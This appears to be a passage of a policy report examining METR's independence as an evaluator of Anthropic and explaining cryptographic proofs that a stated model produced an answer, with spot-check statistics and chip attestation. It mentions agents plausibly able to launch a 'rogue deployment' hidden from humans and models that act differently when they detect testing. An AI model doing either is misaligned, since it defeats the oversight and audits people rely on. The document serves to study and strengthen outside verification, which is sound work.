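The autumn assessment also revealed that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR had the person's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict. This was a sensible precaution, but the prospect of a well-paid job at a developer could influence even evaluators who never receive an offer.

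METR is more independent financially. It is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, though developers give it access and tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Arthur Andersen would have lost fees if it had lost Enron as a client. If METR lost Anthropic, it would lose no fees, but it would lose access it needs to do this kind of work.

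METR's record offers some evidence against the charge of leniency. It rejected the reasoning in the February report, disclosed the redactions, and contradicted the impression that Anthropic had given in August. But it agreed that the risk was low in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here. That agreement is consistent both with Anthropic being right each time and with METR being lenient. A harder test would be a case in which METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

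Two and a half people worked for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, on a question that Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about. The team of six is larger, and METR now has money to hire. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat the autumn assessment.

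Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to this arrangement is less information. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions". It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence but less well on operational independence, because it needs Anthropic's permission, data and equipment.

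The evidence does not show that Anthropic wanted to evade oversight. A few weeks before its shares went on sale, the company let METR publish the finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. This was awkward given its chief executive's call to slow down, but it may well have pleased investors, so publication is weaker evidence of candour than if the finding had been purely embarrassing.

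*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The comparison with bank supervision came from Amodei, not METR.

### Working by permission

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, and it also applies to METR's work with other developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies voluntarily let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents.

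According to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Voluntary access can therefore produce findings that are unfavourable to developers. METR gave each company a private report, then asked which non-public evidence the public version could include. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redactions were important to its conclusions.

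That statement is useful mainly because METR was free to write a different one, as it did about Anthropic in November. If evaluators could not mention redactions, readers could not tell a nearly complete report from one with most of its evidence removed.

But the companies could have refused to take part, and METR could not have compelled them. METR acknowledged in the autumn assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. If a company gave it less access, the public might lose its only view of what happens inside. An evaluator may feel slightly less pressure to soften its criticism in a joint report than in a review of one company, because a company that pulled out while three competitors stayed would attract attention.

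Anthropic used its control over the autumn assessment to drop one of METR's planned checks, which would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR could not insist on seeing the figures. It could only tell the public that the check had not taken place.

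## Cryptographic proof of which model gave an answer

Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR, because Anthropic removed most of the important evidence. Cryptography can replace much of that trust for one narrow claim, that an answer came from the model a company said it was running. A chatbot's customer sees only the reply, so the company or a reseller could have sent the question to a cheaper model, and the reply might read just as well. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets customers check which model answered without seeing the model itself, and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had publicly committed to building such a prototype, so outsiders can see that it kept this promise.

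### A fingerprint of the model

The provider (whoever runs the model for customers) first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works as a fingerprint of the model's weights. It makes this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same string, so the provider cannot later swap in other weights and claim that they match.

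The usual method of committing to a model's weights is a Merkle tree. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value is left. Changing one weight changes that final value. With about a million blocks, the provider can show that a particular block belongs to the committed model by revealing the block and 20 hashes.

Customers cannot rely on a fingerprint that arrives with the answer, because a provider that used a cheaper model could send that model's fingerprint. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system in which a public registry lists the fingerprint when the model is released. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint of a model whose weights are public. For a secret model, a matching fingerprint shows only that the provider is using the weights it committed to, which could have been the cheaper model's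 from the start.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

The provider must next show that it got the answer by running the committed weights on the customer's question. This is possible because checking arithmetic can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices, A and B, by the ordinary method takes 125 billion multiplications. To check the result, C, someone can pick a random list r of 5,000 numbers and test whether:

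A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 75 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost never pass if the numbers in r come from a large enough range.

FlashProve and Sable use more elaborate tests, which do not require the customer to have the matrices. In outline, they work like this:

1. The provider converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary AI software rounds fractions, and its results can depend on the order in which a chip adds them up, so there is no single correct result to prove.
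2. It runs the question and answer through this version and records the intermediate results.
3. It stretches the record with an error-correcting code, so that a small change to the record alters much of the encoded version, and commits to the result.
4. It hashes this commitment to get random challenges, which determine what it must reveal. It cannot pick convenient challenges because they depend on what it has already committed to.
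5. The customer's computer checks the revealed values against each other and against the model's fingerprint.

Sable's code doubles the length of the data, and any two different records then disagree at more than half of the positions. Someone comparing two such records at 20 random positions would miss the difference less than once in a million tries. A dishonest provider can make many attempts in private, so real systems are much stricter. Solberg calculates that each attempt at a false proof has roughly a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing.

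A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. FlashProve achieves this by masking the revealed values with random numbers. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a person who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct every weight in the model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

### Speed, size and cost

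Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Computing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider makes the proofs in batches after it has answered, so they do not delay replies to customers.

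| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | About 44 tokens a second, for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Chip time, as a multiple of running the model | 72 to 94 | 41 to 50 |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
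| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The multiples in the table have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, widely used software for running models, while Solberg compared Sable with his own server for the whole-number model. A standard 8-bit server on the same chip processed a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds. Compared with that, Sable's 92.5-second proof would be about 200 times slower.

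Even so, progress has been fast. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about a minute at the single-request speed given by Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

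FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words, including the question. Its proofs also show less than a customer might assume. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof covers one token, confirming that it is the model's top choice to follow the preceding text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. Chatbots often pick at random among likely words. FlashProve does not check that this choice was fair and cannot detect whether the provider cut a reply short, whereas Sable checks both.

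The guarantee depends on the software as well as the mathematics. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main security properties in Lean, which mathematicians also use. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Someone still has to judge whether the Lean statements express what a customer wants to know. A flaw in the hash function could also let a provider forge proofs.

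### Checking 60 answers

At more than 70 times the cost of running the model, few providers would prove every answer. They don't need to. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of answers, and customers demand proof for 60 answers chosen at random. If a proof is impossible for any substituted answer, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many answers the provider gives. Proving 60 answers out of 60,000, at 72 times the normal computing per answer, adds only about 7% to the provider's total computing. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, 60 Sable proofs would cost $3.84. Rarer cheating takes more checks to catch. If the provider substituted only 1% of answers, 60 checks would have a 45% chance of finding a substituted answer, and reaching 95% would take about 300 checks.

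The provider must not know which answers customers will check until it has given them. The sample also has to cover all customers. If only large business customers asked for proofs, a provider could give everyone else a cheaper model without being caught.

FlashProve checks only one token by default, which makes detection less likely than this calculation suggests, because a cheaper model often picks the same next token as a better one. Suppose the two models agree on 80% of tokens. A one-token check would then expose only a fifth of the substituted answers it tested, and 60 checks would catch the provider 45% of the time instead of 95%. Checking whole replies largely solves this, since two models are very unlikely to agree on every token of a long answer.

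A provider that honestly served the ordinary 16-bit model could also fail the check. On two sets of test text, FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different top word from the ordinary model 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. At the lower rate, 60 one-token checks would produce about four false alarms. The provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version to customers, which may reduce quality somewhat. Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

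In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion. The provider runs its ordinary software and then proves a random sample of steps within each answer, allowing for normal rounding. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. In Song's test on a model with 0.6 billion weights, the newest version of the prover took 450 seconds of chip time per proof, so it is far from handling a model of Llama 4 Maverick's size.

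Someone who has the model's weights can use a check that needs much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, and the checker compares it with the activity in their own run. This method could suit a regulator with a copy of the model, but not the customer of a company that keeps its weights secret.

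### Letting the chip sign for it

Some chips can provide evidence of what they are running through a method called remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, and the chip signs a statement containing the hashes. A customer can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hashes with those of software that outsiders have examined. If that software also hashes the weights before loading them, the signed statement identifies the model. The 2020 report recommended secure chips partly for this reason.

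Attestation needs far less computing than a cryptographic proof, because the chip runs the model normally and only has to sign a short statement. It is also available now, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to tampering. Song notes that the method ties a provider to particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection offered by Nvidia's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the developer is the suspect, because it may control the building where the chips are.

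The developer may also decide which software counts as trustworthy. In a design by Anthropic for protecting data and weights, a "keyserver" determines this. Anthropic has considered letting other parties examine the code and run their own keyservers, which would make the design more useful as an outside check. A provider could also attest to every answer and give cryptographic proofs for a random sample. To cheat regularly, it would then have to defeat both the chip's protection and the spot checks.

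### Carrying an audit over to the model in use

A valid proof shows which model gave an answer, but not whether the model is safe or how the developer trained it. To check a company's claim that it kept information about biological weapons out of the training data, outsiders need evidence about the training run, which involves vastly more computation than a single answer.

The proof becomes more useful when an auditor has tested the same weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed tying test results to particular weights and then letting users challenge the provider to show that it is still running them. An audit could do this in four steps:

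1. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint before the audit starts.
2. The auditor sends its test questions, and the developer returns a proof with each answer. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 short answers would take one H100 about 2.6 hours.
3. The auditor prints the fingerprint in its report, next to the results.
4. Once the model is on sale, customers or a second evaluator demand proofs for random answers and check them against the printed fingerprint.

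If proofs covering the whole of 60 randomly chosen replies all match the claimed model, customers can be 95% confident that other models produced less than about 5% of the replies. These checks would also give evidence that customers get the tested model, which an auditor at the lowest of the four proposed assurance levels otherwise has to take on the developer's word.

Filters that block dangerous requests are often separate programs, which proofs for the model's weights would not cover. A developer could switch off such a filter after the audit and still produce valid proofs. Song's commitment includes the hidden instructions a provider gives its model, but a separate filter model would need its own commitment. The proofs also cannot show that a model behaves for customers as it did for the auditor, because the same weights may respond differently if the model detects that it is being tested.

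A fingerprint shows that a model has changed but not by how much. If OpenAI had published fingerprints for both versions of o3, anyone could have seen that it was selling a different model from the one it had tested in December. But correcting a single weight also changes the fingerprint, so an auditor would have to review even a harmless repair and add the new fingerprint to its report.

Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company's chips are serving only approved models. Constantin connects this suggestion to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. The check would work only if the regulator knew about all of the company's chips, including any used for an undeclared model.
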